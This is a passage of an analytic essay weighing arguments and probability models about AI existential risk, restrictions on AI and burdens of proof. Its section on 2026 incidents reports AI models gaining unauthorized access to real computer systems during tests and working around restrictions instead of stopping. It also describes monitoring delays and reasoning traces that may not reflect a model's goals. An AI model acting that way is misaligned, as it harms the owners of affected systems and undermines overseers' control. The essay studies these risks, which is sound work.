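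The percentages in the table deserve the same doubt as any p(doom), since they also come from judgment. As with the alien starship, the answer also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone with no idea who gives every story a 50% chance gets a risk of 6.25% with four stories, about 3% with five and 50% with one. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a fifth, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. Replying to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this addition and agreed that leaving out stories makes their method an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. The bound holds only if the chances assigned to the four stories aren't too high.

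These results also aren't directly comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100. The paper's definition of "doom" includes near-extinction and permanent loss of human autonomy, and the period it covers is a few thousand years. A 6.25% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years would be about 0.2% per century. The paper gives reasons to expect the danger to be uneven, but the example shows how much the long horizon matters. The taxonomy is useful for questioning an optimist, but it is a poor way to calculate a probability.

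### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies reported several failures of control. They provide some evidence about all three reasons for expecting safety.

In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later edited a record of what Mythos 5 had seen to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, and the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged that it was more likely to cause real harm.

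Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never hid what they did and sometimes tried to stop the task. The company thought the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some of these actions happened during the company's own everyday use of Claude, so artificial cyberattack exercises can't be the whole explanation.

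In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

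OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so, because the delay was short and OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Anyone who cites the shelved model as proof that incentives work should also say what would prove that they don't. One example might be a company that sees a rival about to get ahead and so releases a model that failed the company's own tests.

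The July incidents fit less well with the argument from gradual deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But Anthropic's models reached other people's computers before the company released them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting a test to the internet is a kind of accidental deployment. That would mean a company can deploy a system without knowing it, and that the period before release isn't reliably safe.

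The record on human control is mixed. People discovered the failures, corrected them and told the public, and nobody reported a catastrophe. But the safeguard that failed in July was a basic one that was meant to keep a test off the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for software. Fortune also notes research showing that the reasoning a model writes out does not always accurately reflect its goals.

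These incidents say much less about extinction than about corporate safety practices. People who expect AI to stay under control also expect accidents along the way, followed by repairs. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. They think incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Their new estimate should be

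$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.6}\approx 7\%$$

The 90% and 60% are invented, but a few contained incidents could turn a low estimate into a high one only if the two numbers were very far apart. By the same reasoning, the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet is weak evidence of safety, because most people who expect a catastrophe didn't expect it by 2026.

### The claim that restrictions increase the risk

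Narayanan and Kapoor ended *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by forecasting that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They promised to defend this claim in a later essay.

A reader named Aryeh Englander objected in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. He was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable and have no good reference class, but asked how anyone could then say confidently that restrictions would increase the risk. He added that he didn't think the opposite was clear either. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander suggested that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

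We can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the risk. A building manager doesn't need to estimate the chance of a fire to know that locking the emergency exit makes a fire more dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor had a mechanism like that, their doubts about p(doom) wouldn't undermine it. But if the locked door also keeps out arsonists, it makes fires rarer as well as deadlier, and the manager needs at least a rough idea of the size of both effects to tell whether locking it does more good than harm.

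Restrictions on AI look more like the second case, and Narayanan and Kapoor came close to saying so in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that nonproliferation (limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI) might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen other risks if AI is a normal technology. They also conceded that the consequences of every policy, including doing nothing, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They then wrote that nonproliferation "might" make catastrophic risks worse, where a year earlier they had written "likely". They weren't consistent about this, since near the end of the essay they wrote that, with few exceptions, such measures worsen AI risks in the long run.

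Their own division into two kinds of future shows what the stronger claim requires. Let *w* be the probability that AI becomes a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. Suppose that a restriction lowers existential risk by *b* in that future and raises it by *h* if AI is a normal technology. It then increases the overall risk only if

$$(1-w)\,h > w\,b$$

If the restriction doubled existential risk from 0.1% to 0.2% in the normal future and cut it from 20% to 15% in the other, it would increase the overall risk only for values of *w* below about 2%. Other numbers would give a different threshold, and if the restriction raised the risk in both futures, it would increase the overall risk whatever the value of *w*. Without an argument that it raises the risk in both, "likely to increase x-risk" depends on a low value of *w*, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply that sort of number.

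Arguing that a restriction would increase *existential* risk is harder than arguing that it would do more harm than good. A restriction may raise prices and reduce research and competition, and these harms count against it even if they don't threaten humanity's survival.

### Which mechanisms have evidence behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor have offered several mechanisms since 2024, and some have much better support than others.

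The best supported of these forecasts is that restrictions would cause only a short delay. Many organizations know how to build capable models, training methods keep getting cheaper, and countries can copy one another. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the most advanced models and what is publicly available at "at most a few months". Anyone can check this by comparing models. But companies now freely publish open models and sell access to their best systems, so the current gap doesn't show how long it would be if governments stopped them.

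Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no similar physical bottleneck. Cappelen and colleagues partly disagree. Large models need specialized chips that are scarce and very hard to manufacture, and researchers have proposed ways to monitor how people use them. Whether controlling chips could make restrictions enforceable depends on how quickly training costs fall, which researchers can measure. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would fail, that doesn't show that restrictions would increase the danger. A delay of even a few months could be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

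The argument about single points of failure also has a precedent. In the 2000s so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one flaw could let a worm spread around the world. If licensing left most products dependent on two or three AI models, a flaw in one of them could do similar damage. That is a sound reason to worry about market concentration, but it is less clear how much a licensing law would add to it. The Windows worms were also expensive but came nowhere near threatening civilization.

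Restrictions could also keep useful tools from defenders. Security researchers have long used automatic bug-finding programs, which have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They admit that attackers may gain the advantage for a while, as they did when computer viruses first spread, because an attacker can use a new tool at once while a hospital needs time to update its equipment. The historical evidence is good for software, but it doesn't carry over easily to biology, where nobody can distribute a fix overnight.

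They also argue that a society that trusts in restrictions will neglect its other defenses, so if someone finds a cheap way to train powerful models, everyone will get them at once and few will be ready. This could happen, but it depends on how governments would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the same reply to Thompson, describe the US government's investment in these defenses as underwhelming, although it has never enforced strict nonproliferation for AI. So governments seem able to neglect these defenses even without restrictions to rely on.

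The mechanism that would matter most for extinction has the least support. Narayanan and Kapoor think the habit of centralizing control leads developers to give AI systems more autonomy, more personal data and more responsibility for safety decisions, which makes a dangerous superintelligence more likely. They cite no case in which this has happened. Their claim is no better supported by a reference class or tested theory than the usual stories of AI takeover, so a reader who sets those stories aside as speculation should treat this mechanism the same way.

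An unqualified forecast that a faster pace does no harm is harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people needn't worry so much about how fast AI capabilities develop, because society can shape the effects later, when it puts AI to use. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues conceded that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they warned against preserving the status quo for its own sake. OpenAI slowed down in August to give itself time to meet its own standards for monitoring and security. If the company was right that it needed those weeks, going faster would have meant falling short of those standards.

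### How forecasts of slow progress have fared

Safety by default depends on having time to notice and fix problems, so it matters whether forecasters tend to be surprised by how fast AI improves. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 risk tournament were surprised, notably by AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given the medal an 8.6% chance, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. That ratio measures how strongly the result favors the experts over the superforecasters, and it is modest evidence from a single question.

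In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded in a discussion with one of them that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong. They add that many people wrongly expected AI to manipulate elections soon, while few foresaw that chatbots would contribute to delusions in some users.

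This is a fair point against confident stories of catastrophe, but it applies equally to confident stories of safety, because both are partly predictions about society. The claim that companies, regulators and users will react in time is one such prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more testable prediction in 2025. They thought that human experts were already close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast events such as elections, and that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems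 in a separate comparison on questions from that summer. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

A tie is consistent with the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to catch up with people and then stop improving. But the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so AI might go on to overtake people, and a clear lead would count against the prediction. It would also weaken their broader view that AI can't far surpass people in most important areas, a view that supports their confidence in human oversight.

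In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the new forecast was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

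Other forecasters expect a broader milestone to take much longer. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. These forecasts and the earlier one about replacing AI researchers could all be right, because the milestones differ. But they are hard to reconcile if replacing AI researchers would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

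The record gives some reason to adjust forecasts toward faster progress, but it doesn't show how far to adjust them. A person could also make the full adjustment without changing their mind about whether powerful AI can be controlled.

### Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity

By the summer of 2026, Narayanan had put an explicit condition on his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he told a machine-learning conference that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and the improved AI then does the research faster.

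The condition is now more prominent than it was. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, such as drug trials and banks' control over who can move money. They accepted that parts of the framework might eventually need revision, but only further in the future than anyone can usefully plan for. Narayanan still says he isn't very worried about self-improvement, and he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he thinks people should take self-improvement seriously.

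This exception makes the forecast easier to defend but less reassuring. Suppose AI is certain to stay under control unless there is a discontinuity. The total risk of catastrophe is then *d* × *c*, where *d* is the chance of a discontinuity and *c* is the chance that a discontinuity leads to catastrophe. Narayanan gives no figure for either. If *d* could be anywhere from 1% to 50% and *c* anywhere from 1% to 20%, the risk is between 0.01% and 10%. Someone who cites the framework as a reason not to worry about extinction also needs a reason to think that *d* or *c* is small.

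Kapoor and colleagues are now investigating the first of these. In November 2026 they announced a research organization that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. They think most existing tests give little evidence about the messier work of deciding what to study and whether a result means anything, because they use tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved quickly. In their first trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the trial as models improve, which they expect to happen quickly.

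## Testing the case for restricting AI by the same standard

People who want governments to restrict AI make forecasts too, and they can be just as selective about uncertainty. Some put p(doom) above 90% and also say nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Others think uncertainty about AI calls for caution but show little doubt about what a pause would achieve, or never mention the downsides of a delay.

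### Hard calls and easy calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. They don't claim to know exactly how superintelligence would kill everyone, and the book's introduction explains why they see no contradiction between this and calling for a ban. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the introduction's example of a lottery ticket, which anyone can predict won't win even though nobody can predict the winning numbers. Their online supplement to the introduction, *Resources for Introduction*, has the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their easy call about AI is that people will lose control of it by default.

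A high p(doom) is therefore consistent with ignorance about the details. Cowen could defend his optimism the same way, but he, like Yudkowsky and Soares, would need to know the odds about as well as a casino does. We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know that millions of tickets compete for one jackpot. Nobody has a similar count of the goals that training might give an AI.

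Chess may be a better comparison for advocates of restricting AI. I can predict that a grandmaster will beat me even though I can't predict the moves. That prediction rests on a long record of games between strong and weak players, and on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win. A superintelligence would be the stronger player by definition, but the dispute is over whether it would want anything that requires defeating us.

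The title's claim is at least conditional on someone building superintelligence. A p(doom) without that condition also includes a forecast of what companies and governments will do, which seems hard to predict. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Anyone who takes that forecast seriously should also doubt that humanity would try hard enough to enforce a worldwide ban. One contributor to the discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* avoids the problem by asking for the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present methods.

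Even the conditional probability needs support. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* points out that evidence can't decide between two theories that predict it equally well. If "AI will deceive us and take over" and "institutions will keep AI safe" both predict the world as it is today, then today's world gives no reason to change their estimate to someone who started at 95% or someone who started at 1%. To move from 50% to 95%, a person needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The incidents of 2026 are probably not evidence that strong. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on theory, so readers should ask them for what the founders of Mechanize demanded: a prediction about today's systems that rival theories don't make.

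Timing is another difficulty for the case for restricting AI. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, accepts that AI far beyond human ability would eventually be dangerous, but doubts that this establishes specific dangers in the near future. The long-run dangers may first appear in limited, milder forms. A supporter of a ban can answer that nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes dangerous, so stopping early is better. That is a fair use of uncertainty, but it doesn't justify a p(doom) of 95% for the next generation of models.

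### Where ignorance leads

Someone who distrusts any single estimate may model the uncertainty instead, but the answer then depends heavily on the model's structure. Suppose that three independent factors affect whether a catastrophe happens, and we know only that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. In one model a catastrophe needs all three factors, and in another any one is enough.

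| Factors at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk if all three are needed | Risk if any one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% | 91.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% | 99.1% |
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| **Mean risk** | | **12.5%** | **87.5%** |

In the model that requires all three factors, half the cases have a risk of 0.9% or less and half have a risk of 8.1% or more, so the median lies between those figures. In the other model, the median lies between 91.9% and 99.1%. If we knew that each factor was exactly 50%, the risk would be 12.5% in the first model and 87.5% in the second. Our ignorance about the factors therefore doesn't change the mean in either model, but it lowers the median risk in the first and raises it in the second.

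*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, uses a model of the first kind, developed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its six steps run from strong incentives to build powerful AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity and an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. A single low answer is enough to make the product small, because the other answers can't exceed 100%.

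Even if we probably live in a low-risk world, the overall risk may not be low. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.01%, the number to bet on is the plain average, about 25%. Bates's headline figure is a geometric mean of odds, a method that would give about 1% in this example because it gives much more weight to very small risks. The plain average of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%, and in roughly one simulation in twenty the risk was 50% or more. Bates didn't dismiss the danger, and wrote that a 1.6% chance of dying would be a reason to think very hard before donating bone marrow.

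Drawing each step's estimate from a different person also assumes that the steps are independent. They may not be, since an unexpectedly capable AI would be both more tempting to use and harder to contain. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. If the factors in the three-factor example are always all high or all low, the mean risk is 36.5% when catastrophe needs all three and 63.5% when any one suffices, so the two models are much closer together.

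A reader on LessWrong pointed out that if catastrophe happens *unless* several things all go right, uncertainty about each of them pushes the typical estimate up. The mean need not rise, as the table shows, though the reader thought it would. Framing catastrophe with "unless" doesn't always raise the typical estimate either. Cappelen and colleagues describe four survival stories, and humanity is destroyed unless at least one comes true, so all four must fail. *What are the odds?* (2025) compares the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if an arrow can pass through a hole in every slice. Uncertainty about the stories lowers the typical estimate, as it does in Bates's model.

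To get the opposite result, someone has to argue that survival requires several things at once. For example, alignment methods might have to work, every leading company might have to use them, and nobody could be allowed to steal an unsafe AI model. A realistic estimate would probably include several routes to catastrophe, each with several steps. An author who multiplies only the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, or only those of the conditions for survival, is therefore making a substantive assumption about AI, even if they call the inputs uncertain.

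### What a delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that calls for a halt often leave out the people who would die during it, about 170,000 a day. He thinks superintelligence could cure disease and aging, so one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays healthy. He compares humanity instead to a heart patient considering a risky operation.

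His simplest model counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but only because the model assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring 1,400-year lives. If success has a 1% chance of bringing them and otherwise changes nothing, the limit on *x* falls to about 25%. If success adds only one year of life on average, the limit falls to 2.4%. Someone who rejects p(doom) because it has no reference class can't use the 97% figure, since 1,400-year lives have no reference class either.

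Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of delay costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people the launch might have saved. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points. The people who die in that year had only a 50% chance of being saved, so the loss is about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year gains less and costs more. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch when the risk reaches

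$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* measures how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *p*\* is about 19%, and the risk reaches that level after a little over nine years. If the risk halves each year, people should wait until it is about 3.4%. Nobody knows *r*, and Bostrom tries values from no progress at all to a 99% reduction each year. In most cases, the best delay is under ten years. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

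Yudkowsky and Soares are close to that last case, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban forgoes no cures, so they can consistently leave cures out of their calculation. People who would support an indefinite moratorium because of a one-in-ten risk of extinction can't leave cures out for that reason. They expect humanity to survive AI nine times out of ten, so they need to say what they think AI would do for people in those cases.

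Some advocates of restricting AI can answer that Bostrom should have counted future generations. He showed in a 2003 paper that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in existential risk. An advocate who counts them has considered the harm of delay and found it comparatively small. That reasoning isn't selective, but it brings back the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor compared to Pascal's wager.

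In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers objected that living people also care about their children and about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he was analyzing one part of a larger moral question, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Another reader pointed out that in Bostrom's simple model, killing 97% of humanity today so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is a slight improvement, because it gives an average of 42 years per person, and people now have 40 left. Most people would refuse that trade, so the 97% limit can't guide policy by itself.

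A narrower restriction would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. A commenter on *The costs of caution* argues that self-driving cars have little in common with large language models, so slowing one needn't delay the other. Medical benefits may not all be separable in this way, because AI good enough at biology to find cures might also help design viruses, a danger raised in the same discussion. The largest benefits Bostrom describes come from superintelligence itself, so no exemption could preserve them under a ban on superintelligence.

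Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly toward human-level AI and be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads this advice as mostly a case for rushing and finds it abhorrent. He is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he has a personal stake in the risk as well as in the cures.

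### Precaution on both sides

Bostrom's advice to pause late depends on another forecast, that safety research will speed up greatly once people can study the finished system, then slow down after a year or so. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the objections to slowing AI, that safety work may be most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system. Bostrom's forecast is plausible but untested, because nobody has ever had such a system to study.

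Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, from secret development to a ban that never ends. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Supporters of a pause reply that several of his examples merely describe a pause that fails, and that a realistic pause would end once there was broad agreement that continuing was safe or worth the risk. They are forecasting that governments would reach such an agreement and act on it. A person who says "we can't rule out extinction" has to accept "we can't rule out a permanent global police state" as the same kind of argument and compare the two.

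Sunstein raised this problem for environmental law in 2003. The strong precautionary principle requires regulation even without proof that harm is likely, and he objected that regulation can cause serious harm too. Banning nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may lead to more coal burning, and strict drug testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also delays good ones. Applied evenly, the principle rules out both banning nuclear power and allowing it. Sunstein thinks it seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. Deaths from old age are easy to overlook because they would continue at the usual rate during a pause in AI development.

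The objection doesn't defeat a weaker version of the precautionary principle, which says only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk. Sunstein accepts this version, and it applies to both the risks of AI and the risks of a pause. It counts against opposing all safety rules because nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't require a government to impose a moratorium.

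Versions of the precautionary principle that limit which risks count can also be defended. Sunstein later defended one for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, provided that governments also consider the downsides of the precautions. This principle is a clear guide if only one of the options could end in catastrophe. But continuing AI development and halting it both might, since a halt leaves dangers such as nuclear war in place. Advocates of a halt can reply that humanity has survived eighty years with nuclear weapons and has no such record with superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument for worrying more about AI, but it compares the likelihood of two catastrophes, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

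## Reasons offered for holding the two sides to different standards

Narayanan and Kapoor openly hold high estimates of AI risk to a stricter standard than low ones, and explain why in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that advocates use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, so advocates must defend those estimates against the charge of inflation. They treat reasons for thinking the estimates too low as out of scope. They would want the same scrutiny for underestimates if "in some strange future world" people argued for restrictions because the risk was low. Since they are open about the double standard, it is a fault only if their reasons for it are bad.

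### What a burden of evidence decides

A burden of evidence decides what happens when the evidence runs out. Criminal courts acquit in that case, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone put a number on the reason: it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold. Let *W* be the harm of acting when one shouldn't, and *M* the harm of failing to act when one should. If *p* is the chance that action is called for, acting is better on average when

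$$p>\frac{W}{W+M}$$

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt. By the same reasoning, if a needless licensing law meant to prevent catastrophe does a hundredth as much harm as failing to pass a necessary one, the law is worth passing once the chance that it is needed exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

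If the burden depended on how bad each mistake would be, it would therefore be light for people who want to prevent extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation, so they base the burden on a view about what governments may do to people.

Placing a heavy burden of proof on people who call for action on AI risk doesn't justify ignoring reasons the risk may be underestimated. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but the court still considers evidence that a witness may have played down what happened. Suppose an estimate of 3% might be three times too high for one reason and three times too low for another. Someone who considers only the first reason will end up at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they aren't producing their own estimate, and that unanswered doubts about whether other people's estimates are inflated are enough to stop a government from relying on them.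 That is fair, but it supports only the conclusion that the estimates are unreliable. Showing that they are probably too high requires considering errors in both directions.

When nobody meets the burden of proof, the default outcome applies, but it hasn't been shown to be correct. A jury that acquits a man of murder hasn't found that he is innocent, and the victim's family can still win a civil suit against him, where the standard of proof is lower. Similarly, a legislature that rejects a licensing law for lack of proof hasn't learned that the risk is small, and an insurer or a hospital that faces the same risk can still prepare for it. Anyone who argues that AI must be safe because the other side hasn't proved the danger is treating a rule about who has to prove their case as a prediction about AI.

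### Coercion and controversial beliefs

In *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that it is unclear how to quantify a violation, so a cost-benefit analysis will tend to leave it out. They also think people care about the principle in practice. Some opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates were mainly worried that the government was exceeding its authority, because they didn't share the bill's premises.

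The philosopher John Rawls made a similar demand, chiefly for constitutions and matters of basic justice, and he let citizens appeal to uncontroversial science. Claims about superintelligence are controversial, which favors Narayanan and Kapoor. But a software licensing law isn't a constitutional matter, and legislatures routinely impose tariffs and taxes based on economic forecasts that reasonable people reject.

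A more serious difficulty is that AI developers also impose risks on other people. If a company trains a model that has some chance of escaping control and killing everyone, eight billion people bear the risk, and almost none of them agreed to it. They can reasonably reject the company's belief that the model is safe enough, but if the state doesn't intervene, the company can act on that belief and put them at risk anyway.

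One answer is that the principle limits what the *state* may do, and private people take risks with one another's lives whenever they drive. But liberal states also ban drunk driving, even when it hurts no one, and few people call that illegitimate, because crash statistics show the danger too clearly for a reasonable person to deny. There are no such statistics for superintelligence. The dispute is therefore about whether someone may go ahead with an activity or must wait when reasonable people disagree over whether it endangers others. The principle as Narayanan and Kapoor state it doesn't settle this, since the developer and the bystander both have a freedom at stake.

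Governments have often acted on threats that nobody could quantify. In early 2020, many closed schools and borders before anyone knew how deadly COVID-19 was. During the Cold War, governments spent heavily to deter a nuclear attack, even though nobody could calculate its likelihood from past frequency.

In their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe American security measures that were accepted and others that were narrowed or reversed. Terrorism with dynamite helped lead to expanded FBI surveillance, which the country accepted. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also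 restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

These cases show that democracies don't treat a missing probability as a bar to coercion, though they don't show that the coercion was wise. Much of what states do about unquantified threats is also spending, for example on vaccine stockpiles, and Narayanan and Kapoor support similar spending on defenses against AI. The nearest precedent for limiting who may have a technology is nuclear nonproliferation. Nobody knew how likely a nuclear war was, but everyone had known since 1945 what the weapon could do. Reasonable people also disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether it would be dangerous.

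### Thompson and the test for extraordinary measures

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He agreed that AI had so far affected the economy much as an ordinary technology would, with average growth and US unemployment below 5%. But he took seriously the argument that AI might start to improve itself and quickly develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives this a 60% chance of starting by 2028, and noted that prediction markets gave the Democrats the same chance of winning the next presidential election. The two figures have very different support, because traders can use polls and past elections, while Clark was judging an unprecedented event that his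 own company might bring about.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Thompson could understand a government that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He could also understand one that treats AI as abnormal and makes "extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. He concluded that AI is abnormal, partly because even its developers don't know what new abilities and risks will emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as support for extraordinary measures. Since Thompson hadn't said exactly what he meant by the term, they defined it themselves. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

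- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people anticipate and not harm that has already occurred. This counts for more if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

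They ask for a stronger justification the more of these features a policy has. This seems a sensible way to judge a presidential decree banning open-weight models because terrorists might use them. Such a ban would have all three features and would take a useful tool away from many people who have done nothing wrong.

The test is much less demanding for a law aimed at loss of control. A criminal who misuses a model is directly responsible, but there is no criminal when a model escapes from its developer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the companies that develop and deploy AI primary responsibility for preventing accidents. If a legislature used its usual process to pass a law requiring developers to test for loss of control, only the first feature would apply, and it is unavoidable because a law can't prevent extinction unless it takes effect beforehand.

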